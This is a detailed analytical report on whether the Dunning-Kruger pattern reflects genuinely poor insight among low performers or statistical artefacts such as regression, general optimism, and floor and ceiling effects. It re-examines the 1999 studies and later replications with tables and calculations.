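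In 2002 Kruger and Dunning replied to Krueger and Mueller, concentrating on the unreliability of the tests, meaning the part of a score that comes from luck. Krueger and Mueller had pointed out that, because of luck, the worst scorers are not as weak as they seem and the best are not as strong. Kruger and Dunning agreed that this contributes to the errors, but wrote that "it cannot fully explain this miscalibration". In *Why the unskilled are unaware* (2008), Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, including Kruger and Dunning, corrected for unreliability on a college exam. By Dunning's account, the correction barely changed the bottom performers' overestimates, in percentile or raw terms.

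Replication Index argues that this reply dealt with the smaller of two objections. Luck on the test weakens the correlation between scores and self-estimates, but so does noise in the self-estimates, which correcting the test does not remove. If a test has a reliability of 0.8, ability accounts for 80% of the variance in its scores. Correcting for the rest divides the correlation by the square root of 0.8, which raises it only from 0.40 to 0.45. The noise-plus-bias account therefore also predicts that most of the pattern will remain after the correction.

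The raw-score result is harder to reconcile with Burson and colleagues' two equations. In raw points, the equations describe a line flattened only by luck on the test, so it should become as steep as the diagonal after the correction. It did not, so people must be doing more than adding noise to a true impression, such as pulling their estimates toward a typical score. Both accounts allow for this, which leaves the question of whether weak performers do it more than strong ones.

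Another way to remove the effect of luck is to sort people by a different measure from the one they are estimating. McIntosh and Della Sala call the usual practice "double-dipping" because researchers use the same score to decide who is weak and to calculate how wrong people's estimates were. Someone who had an unlucky day is then likely to count as both weak and overconfident. Feld, Sauermann and de Grip (2017) asked economics students to estimate their result on an exam and sorted them by their grades in earlier courses. Dunning writes that the pattern shrank somewhat but "survived quite well", and his own group now uses this technique where it can. Jansen and colleagues describe the same study as an attempt to show that measurement error could account for most of the pattern. The two descriptions are compatible, because luck can explain much of the pattern without explaining all of it.

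### What "insensitivity to evidence" means

Jansen and colleagues built a model in which the two accounts predict lines of different shapes, and collected enough data to tell the shapes apart. In the model, people who have just finished a test use Bayes' rule to estimate their own ability. They start with a prior expectation of how good they are, look back over their answers to form a belief about which were right, and combine this evidence with the prior. They then convert the resulting estimate of ability into an expected score.

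The link between ability and answers comes from item response theory, the branch of psychology that models the chance of answering a test question correctly. For someone of ability θ facing a question of difficulty β, with five options to choose from, the chance of a correct answer is

*p* = 0.2 + 0.8 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − β))

The 0.2 is the chance of guessing correctly. People don't know for certain whether they were right, so the model adds a number ε, the probability of misjudging an answer. The chance that someone believes an answer to be correct is then

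(1 − ε) · *p* + ε · (1 − *p*)

At ε = 0, people always know whether they were right. At ε = 0.5, their judgments are no better than a coin toss, so their estimate stays at the prior. The model needs no floor or ceiling on ability, because the prior pulls the estimates toward it. An optimistic prior raises the whole line, like the shift in the noise-plus-bias account, and a larger ε makes the line flatter.

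In one version, which Jansen and colleagues call Bayesian inference, ε is the same for everybody. In the other, performance-dependent estimation, ε falls steadily as the score rises. "Insensitivity to evidence in low performers" refers to the second version, in which weak performers get less information from looking back at their own answers, so their self-estimates stay closer to what they expected before the test.

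Jansen and colleagues tested the models on grammar and logical reasoning, with 20 questions per test. The questions were as close to the 1999 originals as Kruger and Dunning could supply. The participants came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and varied far more in age and education than Cornell students. The last row of the table follows from the squared errors that Jansen and colleagues report.

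| | Grammar | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,515 | 3,543 |
| Mean score | 10.17 | 9.45 |
| Mean estimated score | 12.49 | 10.86 |
| Best ε, if the same for everyone | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Best ε, if it depends on the score (none right / all right) | 0.45 / 0.35 | 0.50 / 0.35 |
| BIC (same ε / varying ε; lower is better) | 19,303 / 19,274 | 19,847 / 19,798 |
| Typical error in predicting one person's estimate, in questions (same ε / varying ε) | 3.76 / 3.74 | 3.97 / 3.94 |

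The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) scores a model on how well it fits the data, with a penalty for each extra parameter. The BIC and likelihood-ratio tests favoured the varying ε in both studies. The log Bayes factors were 16.14 and 26.15, so the grammar data were about ten million times more probable under the model with varying insight. A curved line also fitted both data sets better than a straight one.

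Given these figures, the curve is very unlikely to be due to chance, but with thousands of participants even a small effect can be statistically certain. Letting ε vary improved predictions of a person's estimate by about 0.02 questions in grammar and 0.03 in logic. In the best-fitting model for the grammar test, someone with 6 right answers has a 42% chance of misjudging an answer, and someone with 14 right has a 38% chance. By this measure, everyone was poor at checking their answers, and low scorers were slightly worse.

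When Jansen and colleagues grouped people by quartile, a model in which insight varies with skill and one in which it stays constant made nearly indistinguishable predictions. The usual graph therefore can't show whether insight varies with skill, and the constant-insight model reproduces nearly all of the pattern in that graph.

Guessing may also help produce the curve. Someone who guesses every answer gets 4 out of 20 on average, so the difference between scores of 3 and 5 is largely luck, and self-estimates could hardly follow it. The line should therefore be flatter at low scores even if everyone had the same insight. Jansen and colleagues include guessing in their model of how people judge themselves, but they use the score itself as the closest measure of true ability. They also note that few participants had the extreme scores at which the two models differ most.

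### The 2022 exchange

In *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, McIntosh and Della Sala argued that the pattern reflects regression to the mean and a general tendency to optimism. Dunning replied by citing studies by Feld and colleagues and by Jansen and colleagues, along with his own group's corrections for unreliability. He added that the misjudgements are real whatever causes them.

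McIntosh and Della Sala (2022) agreed in their rejoinder, *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, that the pattern is real and strong. They accused Dunning of switching between using "Dunning-Kruger effect" to mean the pattern and using it to mean his explanation of the pattern. They also accepted that avoiding double-dipping does not remove the pattern, but replied that regression occurs between any two imperfectly correlated measures, even ones as precise as height and weight. On Jansen and colleagues' results, they wrote that differences in insight accounted for only a small part of the pattern, at the extremes of ability. The table above supports them on the size of the effect, though Dunning is right that the model with varying insight fitted better.

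Dunning also cited evidence that does not depend on a quartile plot. In a class of 95 medical students learning cardiopulmonary resuscitation, 36 failed. Only 3 of them realised this before watching a video of themselves, and 17 did afterwards. This shows that the students who failed had very poor self-knowledge, but not that they had less insight than the students who passed. If nearly everyone assumed they had passed, those who did pass would have been right without any insight.

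The two sides came closest to agreeing on a question about compound interest. £100 invested at 5% a year grows to £265 in 20 years, but some people think it grows by £5 a year and confidently answer £200. Williams, Dunning and Kruger (2013) found that the pattern is strongest when people apply a mistaken rule like this one. McIntosh and Della Sala agreed that overconfidence can have a psychological cause in such cases. Someone who consistently applies a wrong rule is more confident than someone who is guessing, and equal noise plus a shift common to everyone would not produce that difference.

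### Measuring insight answer by answer

A single guess about one's total score is a poor measure of insight because it may be right by luck. In a 2019 experiment, McIntosh and colleagues instead asked people to point at dots on a touchscreen and rate their confidence after each attempt. People with poor aim were also worse at telling their hits from their misses, as the poor-insight account predicts. The experimenters then gave the inaccurate people bigger dots and the accurate people smaller ones, so that everyone hit about half of them. The less accurate people still had less insight, but they no longer overestimated themselves more than the others.

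McIntosh and colleagues next used puzzles in which people complete a grid of shapes, because pointing at dots is not much like taking a grammar test. The study was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan in advance. Each participant solved 48 puzzles, which measured skill, and then 90 more, rating their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. At the end they estimated their rank and their score. Separate puzzles measured skill and performance, so the analysis avoided double-dipping.

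McIntosh and colleagues used the ratings to calculate how well each person's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. This sensitivity rose with performance, with a correlation of 0.66. They then divided it by how well the person could tell right solutions from wrong ones, to measure self-monitoring relative to the knowledge available for it. That ratio did not improve with performance (a correlation of −0.13, not clearly different from zero). Weak performers were worse at judging their answers because they knew less about the puzzles, but they used what they knew as well as strong performers did.

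The usual pattern appeared. To find its source, McIntosh and colleagues split the link between skill and error in self-estimated rank into paths. The total was −0.54, with negative values meaning that less skilled people overestimate more. The path through performance contributed −0.69, while the paths through insight and confidence together contributed +0.15, slightly weakening the pattern. A large contribution from performance is expected, because the error is the self-estimate minus the performance. The positive sign on the other paths is more informative, because the poor-insight account requires a negative one.

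Participants' estimates of their rank averaged 58.3, above the true average, and showed the usual asymmetry, with bottom performers overestimating by more than top performers underestimated. But their estimates of their scores averaged 62.4, below their actual average of 77.5, and top performers underestimated by more than bottom performers overestimated. The same people taking the same test thus showed opposite asymmetries depending on whether their estimates were too high or too low overall, as the noise-plus-bias account predicts.

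The weakest participants scored barely above chance, but their average confidence was about 2.3, just below the middle of the scale. A defender of the poor-insight account could call that overconfident. McIntosh and colleagues reply that top performers gave about the same rating when they were wrong, so 2.3 may be the number people choose when they're unsure. We can't be sure of either reading without knowing how people use the scale.

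### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In October 2026, McIntosh and colleagues reported a similar result from 537 British adults who answered 30 true-or-false questions about viruses, vaccines and probability. They averaged each person's confidence in right and wrong answers separately, then averaged the two, so that more right answers would not by themselves raise the result. This confidence rose from a predicted 2.0 for the lowest score to 2.7 for the highest, on a scale from 1 to 4. The least knowledgeable people were the least sure of themselves, contrary to the popular image. But their confidence could still have been too high for how little they knew, and the true-or-false test did not allow the finer measures of insight used with the puzzles.

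*Reduced Susceptibility to the Dunning–Kruger Effect in Autistic Employees* reports that autistic participants judged their own analytic thinking more accurately than non-autistic participants did. It argues that the difference must come from insight, because a statistical artefact would have produced equal errors in both groups. But an artefact can produce unequal errors, because the amount of regression depends on how noisy the self-estimates are, and the asymmetry depends on how far they are shifted overall. A group with less noise or a smaller shift will have smaller errors even if insight is unrelated to skill within each group.

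Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025) provide stronger evidence for the poor-insight account in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, using a long-running study of people born in Britain in one week of 1970. They combined 18 ability tests taken at ages 5, 10 and 16 into one index for 4,429 people, which greatly reduces the role of luck on any one test. They built a second index from seven questions answered at 10 and 16, such as whether participants thought they were clever or good at mathematics. They then tested whether the line relating self-assessment to ability bends. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) had also tested for a bend and found no significant departure from a straight line in their own data.

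The relationship between ability and self-assessment was curved. A straight line explained 25.0% of the variation in self-assessment, and adding a squared term raised this to 27.6%. A one-point difference in ability went with an estimated difference of about 0.32 points in self-assessment among people one standard deviation below average ability, and about 0.79 points among people one standard deviation above. Women rated themselves about 0.28 standard deviations lower than men of the same ability, but the curve was similar for both.

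The size of the bend depends on the units used to measure ability. The ability index has a longer tail at the bottom than at the top, which spreads the weakest people along the axis and makes the line flatter there. When Adamecz and colleagues used percentiles instead, the squared term improved the fit by only about 2% of its original value, compared with 10% in the main analysis. The questions also asked children for a general view of themselves, and a child who feels clever may be comparing herself with her classmates, not with the whole country.

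Adamecz and colleagues also added a cubed term to test for the S-shape that Magnus and Peresetsky derived from a floor and a ceiling. Its coefficient was −0.003, with a standard error of 0.006, and it did not improve the fit. The line was steepest among the most able, where a ceiling on self-assessment should have flattened it.

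## Whether the original 1999 tests had binding floors and ceilings

Kruger and Dunning reported enough figures for each of their four studies to compare how close participants were to the ends of the scale with the size of their errors. The result depends mostly on whether participants were estimating their rank among other students or the number of questions they got right.

### The four tests

In Study 1, 65 Cornell undergraduates rated 30 jokes from 1 (not at all funny) to 11 (very funny). Eight professional comedians rated the same jokes, and Kruger and Dunning dropped one comedian whose ratings did not agree with the others'. Each student's score was the correlation between their ratings and those of the remaining seven comedians, so there was no number of right answers to estimate. Students estimated only the percentile rank of their ability to recognise what is funny.

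In Study 2, 45 students answered 20 logic questions from a preparation guide for the law school admission test. They then estimated their percentile ranks in general reasoning ability and on the test, and the number of questions they had answered correctly. Kruger and Dunning added the last estimate because people can get their rank wrong by misjudging either their own performance or everyone else's.

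Study 3 used the same three estimates with 84 students and 20 grammar questions. In each question, part of a sentence was underlined, and students either accepted it or chose one of four rewordings.

In Study 4, 140 students solved ten versions of a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. One version has four cards showing A, 7, B and 4, and a rule that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. Students had to name the cards they needed to turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 4, because only a vowel paired with an even number would break it.

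### Ranks near both ends

Because ranks only compare students with one another, the percentile figures look much the same in every study.

| Study and quartile | Students | Actual rank | Estimated rank on the test | Estimated rank in ability | Room below | Room above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, humour, bottom | 16 | 12 | not asked | 58 | 12 | 87 |
| 2, logic, bottom | 11 | 12 | 62 | 68 | 12 | 87 |
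| 2, logic, top | 13 | 86 | 68 | 74 | 86 | 13 |
| 3, grammar, bottom | 17 | 10 | 61 | 67 | 10 | 89 |
| 3, grammar, top | 19 | 89 | 70 | 72 | 89 | 10 |
| 4, card puzzles, bottom | 37 | 13 | 53 | 55 | 13 | 86 |
| 4, card puzzles, top | 28 | 90 | 79 | 76 | 90 | 9 |

The top quartile in the humour study also placed themselves too low, though Kruger and Dunning give a graph and a significance test for this group but no averages.

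Every group in the table had between 9 and 13 points of room on its near side. How widely their errors scattered follows from the published *t* values. In a paired *t*-test, *t* is the average error divided by *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the errors and *n* is the number of people. Turned around, the formula gives

*s* = average error · √*n* / *t*

For the bottom quartile's rank on the logic test, the standard deviation is 50 × √11 / 11.0, or about 15 points. It is 13 to 18 points for the other groups in Studies 1 to 3. A student near the 12th percentile whose guesses were unbiased but varied this much would have an impression below 0 about 20 to 25% of the time. The nearer end of the percentile scale was therefore close enough to matter for the bottom and top quartiles in all four studies.

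Kruger and Dunning conceded that, for the lowest scorers, overestimation could be seen as a "mathematical verity" and underestimation was "nearly impossible". This is right for ranks, but it overstates the constraint on estimates of the number of correct answers, which they began asking participants for in the next study.

### Scores in the middle of the scale

The last two columns of the next table use the same formula as before. They show the standard deviation of each group's errors and the distance, in those standard deviations, from the group's average score to the nearer end of the scale.

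| Test and quartile | Actual score | Estimated score | Room below | Room above | Standard deviation of errors | Distance to nearer end, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (20 items), bottom | 9.6 | 14.2 | 9.6 | 10.4 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| Logic, top | 16.9 | 14.0 | 16.9 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 0.6 |
| Grammar (20 items), bottom | 9.2 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 10.8 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Grammar, top | 16.4 | 16.9 | 16.4 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
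| Card puzzles (10 items), bottom | 0.3 | 5.5 | 0.3 | 9.7 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Card puzzles, top | 10 | just under 9 | 10 | 0 | not reported | 0 |

On the logic and grammar tests, the bottom quartile got nearly half the questions right. These students had almost as much room to guess too low as too high, and their scores were several standard deviations above the floor. So distance from a perfect score, the reason given in PsyPost's *Everything you thought you knew about the Dunning-Kruger effect might be wrong* (2023), does not explain why they guessed too high.

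The bottom quartile had room to underestimate their scores by as much as they overestimated them, even if the effective floor was the guessing level rather than zero. The questions had five options, so someone who guessed every answer would expect to get 4 out of 20, and a sensible student might never estimate less than that. The bottom quartile overestimated by 4.6 questions in logic and 3.7 in grammar. Errors of the same size in the other direction would have given estimates of 5.0 and 5.5, which are still above 4.

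The top quartile scored closer to the ceiling than the bottom quartile did to the floor. In grammar, the top students were 3.6 questions below the ceiling and their errors were small. They overestimated their scores by half a question, so there is no sign that the ceiling held their estimates down. In logic, the top students were 3.1 questions below the ceiling, and their errors varied enough that some estimates could have hit it. They underestimated their scores by 2.9 questions, a result that just missed the usual threshold for significance, and with only 13 people, a few very low guesses could account for it. The 11 weakest students in that study gave slightly higher estimates of their own scores than the 13 strongest did. In this class, the three self-ratings barely correlated with actual scores, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.19.

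Study 4 differs because both ends of the raw scale were binding. An average of 0.3 across 37 people means at most 12 correct answers among them, so at least 25 solved nothing and could not have underestimated their scores. Picking cards at random would solve about one puzzle in 16, or 0.6 out of ten, twice this group's average. Many of them were probably applying the same wrong rule repeatedly, as people do with the compound interest question. All 28 students in the top quartile had perfect scores and could err only by underestimating them. The tie also put all 28 at the 90th percentile of the 140 participants, if each is credited with beating half of the tied group.

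Scientific American argues that comparing students with one another "grossly exaggerates" the bottom quartile's overestimation. On a 100-point scale, the bottom quartile overestimated its logic score by 23 points and its percentile rank by 50. In grammar, the errors were 19 and 51. The rank errors were larger because the scores were bunched together. In logic, the average scores of the bottom and top quartiles were 7.3 questions apart, while their average ranks were 74 percentile points apart, or about ten percentile points per question. In Study 4, however, the score error was larger, at 52 points compared with 40 for rank.

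A straight line between the averages of the bottom and top quartiles gives a rough estimate of the rank the weakest students would have had if their estimated scores had been true. Their estimated score of 14.2 in logic corresponds to about the 59th percentile, and they guessed the 62nd. Their estimated score of 12.9 in grammar corresponds to about the 51st, and they guessed the 61st. Most of their overestimate of rank on these two tests therefore matches their overestimate of their scores, and those score estimates were well away from both ends of the scale. A floor on the percentile scale could explain only the rest of the overestimate.

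### The lopsided errors

Kruger and Dunning gave two reasons why the pattern was not just an artefact. The first was that regression alone should make the top quartile about as wrong as the bottom one, but the bottom quartile was nearly four times as far off.

This is also a fair reply to anyone who relies on boundaries alone, since the two quartiles were almost equally far from the nearest end of the scale. This is why Krajč and Ortmann needed a skewed distribution of talent.

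The reply is weaker against an explanation that combines regression with a general tendency to overrate oneself. The results below come from subtracting each class's average error from the errors at both ends, as with the made-up class of eight.

| Estimate | Average error of the whole class | Bottom quartile's error | Top quartile's error | Bottom, shift removed | Top, shift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
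| Rank on logic test | +11 | +50 | −18 | +39 | −29 |
| Rank on grammar test | +18 | +51 | −19 | +33 | −37 |
| Rank on card puzzles | +11 | +40 | −11 | +29 | −22 |
| Logic score | +0.4 | +4.6 | −2.9 | +4.2 | −3.3 |
| Grammar score | +1.9 | +3.7 | +0.5 | +1.8 | −1.4 |

Across the three rank estimates, the bottom quartile was on average about three times as far off as the top quartile before the subtraction. Afterwards, the bottom quartile was off by an average of 34 points and the top by 29, and in grammar the top quartile was further off. A shift common to everyone would therefore produce most of the asymmetry.

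Kruger and Dunning read the same figures differently. They reported that the bottom quartile overestimated its ability by 50 percentile points on average and the other three by just over 6, so they attributed most of the better-than-average effect to the weakest students. They admitted that their theory could not explain the remaining 6 points. But a class average can't show whether the shift applies to everyone or mainly to the weakest, because both readings fit the same four quartile means.

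### Training after the test

Kruger and Dunning's second reply was an experiment in which they taught students the skill after the test. If weak students overestimate themselves only because their scores are very low, they reasoned, the teaching should not change the students' self-estimates, since the scores are already fixed. If the students overestimate themselves because they cannot see their mistakes, the teaching should make their self-estimates more accurate.

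In Study 4, students solved the ten card puzzles and estimated their results. A random half then spent about ten minutes on a training packet that explained how to test the rules in such puzzles, while the other half did an unrelated task. Afterward, everyone marked each of their own answers as right or wrong and estimated their results again.

| Bottom quartile | Trained (19), before | Trained, after | Untrained (18), before | Untrained, after |
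|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated score out of 10 | 5.3 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Estimated rank on the test | 51 | 32 | 55 | 55 |
| Estimated rank in ability | 55 | 44 | 55 | 55 |

The trained students' estimates of their scores fell almost to their actual scores, and the remaining error was no longer significant. The untrained students' estimates became slightly less accurate. The trained students' actual scores and the test's floor had not changed, so a nearby floor does not by itself keep estimates high.

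A defender of the boundary-only account could reply that training removed the noise, and that a floor has little effect on people whose impressions are accurate. This fits the data, but it means that the noise depends on how much a person knows about the subject. That is close to what Kruger and Dunning argued, and it contradicts the assumption in Magnus and Peresetsky's model that noise is the same for everyone.

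Students who now believed they had solved one puzzle out of ten still placed themselves at the 32nd percentile, although the bottom quartile actually scored at the 13th. They had learned how badly they had done, but not how well the others had done. The floor of the percentile scale may also explain part of the remaining overestimate, because these students were still very close to it.

The floor also weakens another analysis in the same study, in which Kruger and Dunning measured insight by counting how many of the ten answers each person correctly marked as right or wrong. Someone who solved no puzzles can gain a point only by marking an answer as wrong, so their insight score is ten minus the number of puzzles they think they solved. The averages fit this closely. The untrained bottom quartile thought it had solved 6.3 and scored 3.5 for insight, while the trained students thought they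 had solved 1.0 and scored 9.3. For people with perfect scores, the insight score is the number of answers they marked as right.

Kruger and Dunning found that poor insight predicted inflated self-ratings even with test performance held constant, with coefficients between 0.40 and 0.49 for the first set of ratings. They concluded that poor insight was the link between low skill and overestimation. But among the untrained students in the bottom and top quartiles, insight nearly equals the number of test questions minus the size of the error in the estimated score. The analysis would be more convincing on a test where the weakest students got some answers right and the strongest got some wrong. Training itself does not have this problem, because Kruger and Dunning assigned it at random.

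Kruger and Dunning also described cases in which people with the least skill do not overestimate themselves. Most people know that they cannot translate Slovenian proverbs or rebuild an eight-cylinder engine, and if anything they rate themselves below their peers on such tasks. On this view, people overestimate themselves only when they know enough to come up with an answer that seems reasonable. People who cannot do these tasks at all are as close to a floor as possible, which again suggests that being near a floor is not enough to cause overestimation.

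### Why the best students ranked themselves too low

Kruger and Dunning reported in each of their four studies that able people tended to underestimate themselves. They devoted a section of their general discussion, "The Burden of Expertise", to this tendency and ran an experiment to explain it. Magnus and Peresetsky are therefore mistaken when they write that it is "not discussed" in the 1999 paper. The mistake matters because Kruger and Dunning's explanation is an alternative to the ceiling that Magnus and Peresetsky propose.

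Kruger and Dunning accepted regression as a likely reason that strong students underestimate their rank. But they thought the main cause was the false-consensus effect, people's tendency to assume that others think and answer as they do. On this view, strong students estimate their own scores accurately but overrate their peers.

To test this, Kruger and Dunning invited the bottom and top quartiles from the grammar study back four to six weeks later, and all 36 students came. Each student graded five tests by other participants. Kruger and Dunning chose these tests to have the same average and spread as the whole class, and told the students so. The students then looked at their own test again and repeated their estimates. If the strongest students had been wrong only about their peers, they should now raise their estimated rank but not their estimated score.

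The average ranks before and after grading, which Dunning, in *Dunning Kruger Effect*, reprints, were as follows.

| Quartile and estimate | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, rank on the test | 69.5 | 79.7 | +10.2 |
| Top, rank in grammar ability | 71.6 | 77.2 | +5.6 |
| Bottom, rank on the test | 60.5 | 65.4 | +4.9 |
| Bottom, rank in grammar ability | 66.8 | 63.2 | −3.5 |

The top quartile raised both estimates of rank and did not change its estimated score, as the false-consensus explanation predicts. Neither change in the bottom quartile was significant. No group repeated its estimates without grading other people's tests, so the rise at the top could in principle come from rereading one's own answers. But rereading should also have changed the estimated score.

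The ceiling was 99 both before and after the top students saw other people's tests, so it can't by itself explain why their self-estimates rose. Seeing those tests may have made their impressions less noisy, which would reduce the effect of a ceiling. Even then, the knowledge they lacked at first was about their peers, as Kruger and Dunning had supposed.

The grading task also gave evidence about insight that the floor and ceiling on a student's own score cannot distort, because weak and strong students graded tests with the same spread of scores, most of them far from either end. The top quartile's grades had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, against 0.37 for the bottom quartile. The bottom quartile was off by about 3.5 questions per test and the top quartile by about 1.8. Weak students were therefore worse at recognising good answers, although this does not show how much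 that weakness caused them to overestimate themselves.

The estimated scores support the false-consensus explanation less consistently. The top quartile judged its score accurately in grammar but guessed about three questions too low in logic, although the explanation predicts accuracy in both. In Study 4 it guessed about one question too low, but its scores were perfect, so it could only err downward. Ignoring the direction of errors, Kruger and Dunning found that across these three studies the top quartile was 23% less accurate than the third quartile about its rank but 16% more accurate about its score. Dunning later wrote that top performers don't consistently overestimate or underestimate their scores.

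After grading five of their peers' tests, the top grammar students still placed themselves about nine points below their true percentile rank of 89. False consensus may explain some of this gap, since five tests are a small sample of a class, but regression and the scale's ceiling, ten points above their true rank, may also contribute.

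## Whether boundary effects are large enough

The ends of the percentile scale were close enough to affect the bottom and top quartiles in all four of the 1999 studies, but that does not show how many points the ends could add or remove. The calculations below are this report's own unless a sentence cites a source. They use Kruger and Dunning's scale of 0 to 99, whose midpoint is 49.5, and σ is again the standard deviation of the noise.

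### The middle of the scale as a limit

A scale's floor can raise the average self-estimate of people whose true rank is below the middle. But if errors are symmetric and people have no general tendency to rate themselves too high, that average will still be below the middle.

Under censoring, someone whose true rank is exactly 49.5 gives an average answer of 49.5 if upward and downward errors of the same size are equally likely, because the two ends of the scale are equally far away. An error of 20 points gives 69.5 or 29.5, and an error of 70 points is cut off at 99 or 0, so both pairs average 49.5. If the person were at the 12th percentile instead, with the same errors, each answer would be lower or, if the scale had already cut it off, might stay the same. The average would therefore be below 49.5 unless the errors were so large that every answer landed at one end or the other.

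The argument for truncation is slightly different. If someone's belief centres on 12, then of two ranks equally far from the middle, such as 29.5 and 69.5, the lower is nearer to 12 and therefore more probable. The same is true of every such pair, so the average of the belief is below the middle. This assumes that small errors are more likely than large ones, as they are on a bell curve, and the argument fails without that assumption. If people could only err by exactly 90 points, for example, someone at the 5th percentile would rule out −85 and feel certain of 95. The argument also holds for the random bounds in Magnus and Peresetsky's second model, at every set of values they estimated.

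In Kruger and Dunning's 1999 studies, the bottom quartiles' seven average self-ratings of test rank and general ability ranged from the 53rd to the 68th percentile, all above the limit. Kruger and Dunning report comparisons with the 50th percentile for five of them. The two logic ratings were significantly higher, the humour rating was marginally higher, and the two card-puzzle ratings were not significantly different. Pooling the four studies, they found that the bottom quartiles believed they were above average (Z = 4.64), a result that chance would almost never produce.

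The limit is also generous, because self-ratings approach it only as the noise grows without bound. In that limit, censoring would make half the weakest students write 0 and the other half 99. Even then, a group at the 12.5th percentile would overestimate itself by only 37 points on average, whereas Fortune (2023) calculates an overestimate of almost 50 points for the students who placed themselves at the 62nd percentile.

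More recent self-estimates are above the limit as well. Greenberg and Cobeta gave intelligence tasks to 1,817 people in the United States and asked each how many of 100 random people of their age and gender they would beat on an accurate IQ test. The bottom quartile answered 63 on average and the top quartile 70.

Krajč and Ortmann's skewed pool of talent offers one way around the limit. The proofs assume that errors are symmetric on the scale that people answer on. In Krajč and Ortmann's model, errors are symmetric in talent before the floor cuts them off, and the same step up in talent passes more classmates where the pool is crowded. In their example of 15 people, eight share the lowest of four skill levels, which puts the levels at percentile ranks of about 27, 67, 87 and 97. Someone at the lowest level has probabilities of 0.46, 0.34 and 0.20 of placing themselves at the first, second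 and third levels, which gives an average self-rated rank of 52. The whole group would average 61, and the class averages in 1999 ranged from 61 to 71.

That result is better than the model's critics might expect, but it requires students to use what they know about the pool in one step and ignore it in another. To turn a level of talent into a rank, they need to know that most classmates are near the bottom. When they judge their own level, however, they overlook that the lowest level is by far the most common. If every student took this into account correctly, the self-rated ranks would average 50, as the true ranks do. The skewed pool thus produces the general upward shift that the limit does not, because all the students make this mistake. Schlösser and colleagues' finding that the model failed for poor performers remains a separate problem.

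### How many points the ends can add

The size of the effect under censoring follows from the formula for fixed bounds in the appendix to Magnus and Peresetsky (2022). For a person at *x* on a scale from 0 to *B*, the average error is

σ · [*L*(*x*/σ) − *L*((*B* − *x*)/σ)], where *L*(*z*) = φ(*z*) − *z* · [1 − Φ(*z*)]

As before, φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the share of its area to the left of a point. *L* is the average distance, in units of σ, by which noise carries an impression past an end of the scale, counting impressions that stay inside as zero. Censoring removes that excess, so the floor raises the average answer by the first term and the ceiling lowers it by the second.

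The paired *t*-tests from the humour, logic and grammar studies imply a spread of errors between 11 and 18 points, including for the ratings of ability. For the card puzzles, Kruger and Dunning report only that *t* was above 10, which is too vague to calculate the spread, but their comparison of the same group with the 50th percentile implies a spread of roughly 20 points in the answers. If the spread is 18 points, the largest value from the *t*-tests, someone at the 12th percentile is 0.67σ from the floor. *L*(0.67) is 0.15, so the floor adds 2.7 points, while the ceiling is too far away to matter. At the 88th percentile, the ceiling takes off 3.0 points.

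In the three studies, the bottom quartiles overestimated themselves by 46 to 57 points, and the top quartiles in logic and grammar underestimated themselves by 12 to 19. Errors on the card puzzles were smaller, 40 to 42 points at the bottom and 11 to 14 at the top, but still several times too large for boundary effects alone to explain.

The noise estimate of 18 points is too low, because the ends of the scale squeeze the answers together and make the observed spread smaller than the spread of the underlying impressions. Near the 12th percentile, noise of about 24 points produces an observed spread of 18. Correcting for this raises the boundary effect only to about 5 points at either end.

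The next table shows the average self-rating of someone at the 12th or 88th percentile for larger amounts of noise. Under truncation, σ is the width of the person's belief before they rule out impossible ranks.

| σ | Censoring, true rank 12 | Censoring, true rank 88 | Truncation, true rank 12 | Truncation, true rank 88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 15 | 85 | 20 | 80 |
| 30 | 19 | 81 | 29 | 71 |
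| 60 | 28 | 71 | 42 | 57 |
| Averages observed in 1999 | 53 to 68 | 68 to 79 | 53 to 68 | 68 to 79 |

Censoring would need noise of about 60 to reproduce the top quartiles' underestimates in logic and grammar, and a little more to reproduce the two largest gaps. With noise of about 60, some 43% of students at the 88th percentile would write 99 and another 7% would write 0, even though they outperform nearly everyone. Among the 19 top students in grammar, about eight would rank themselves first and one would rank themselves last. Their errors would have a spread of 34 points, about twice what the *t*-tests give for the top quartiles. Even this much noise would raise the bottom quartile's average estimate only to the 28th percentile.

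Boundary effects explain even less of the error in estimates of the number of correct answers. With the spreads recovered from the *t*-tests, censoring accounts for less than a thousandth of a question of the bottom quartile's overestimates, which were 4.6 questions in logic and 3.7 in grammar. The ceiling matters more for the top quartile in logic, which guessed 2.9 questions too low. It can account for 0.8 of a question, or about 1.4 after allowing for answers squeezed by the ceiling, nearly half of the gap. In the card puzzles, most of the bottom quartile scored zero, and censoring accounts for between one and two puzzles of their 5.2-puzzle overestimate. The floor therefore has a real effect where scores are near zero, but it leaves most of the overestimate unexplained.

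### Wide beliefs that stop at the ends

Truncation does better. The *t*-tests can't rule it out in the same way, because people can be very unsure even when their answers vary little. Uncertainty with a spread of 30 is not absurd for students who know roughly how they did on a test but little about how their classmates did.

At that width, someone at the 88th percentile gives an average answer of 71, which is 17 points too low. The top quartiles placed their test scores at the 68th percentile in logic and the 70th in grammar, and their ability at the 74th and 72nd. A ceiling acting on uncertain but unbiased beliefs could therefore explain all or nearly all of the underestimation at the top. Kruger and Dunning's rival explanation, that top students overrate their peers, may still be right, but the size of the error alone is no reason to prefer it.

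The same belief puts the bottom quartile's estimate at only the 29th percentile, 24 points below the lowest average for any bottom quartile in Kruger and Dunning's 1999 paper. Widening the belief doesn't help, because it moves the estimates of both the bottom and top quartiles toward 49.5. By the time the bottom quartile's estimate rises to 42, the top quartile's has fallen to 57, well below any average the paper reports for a top quartile.

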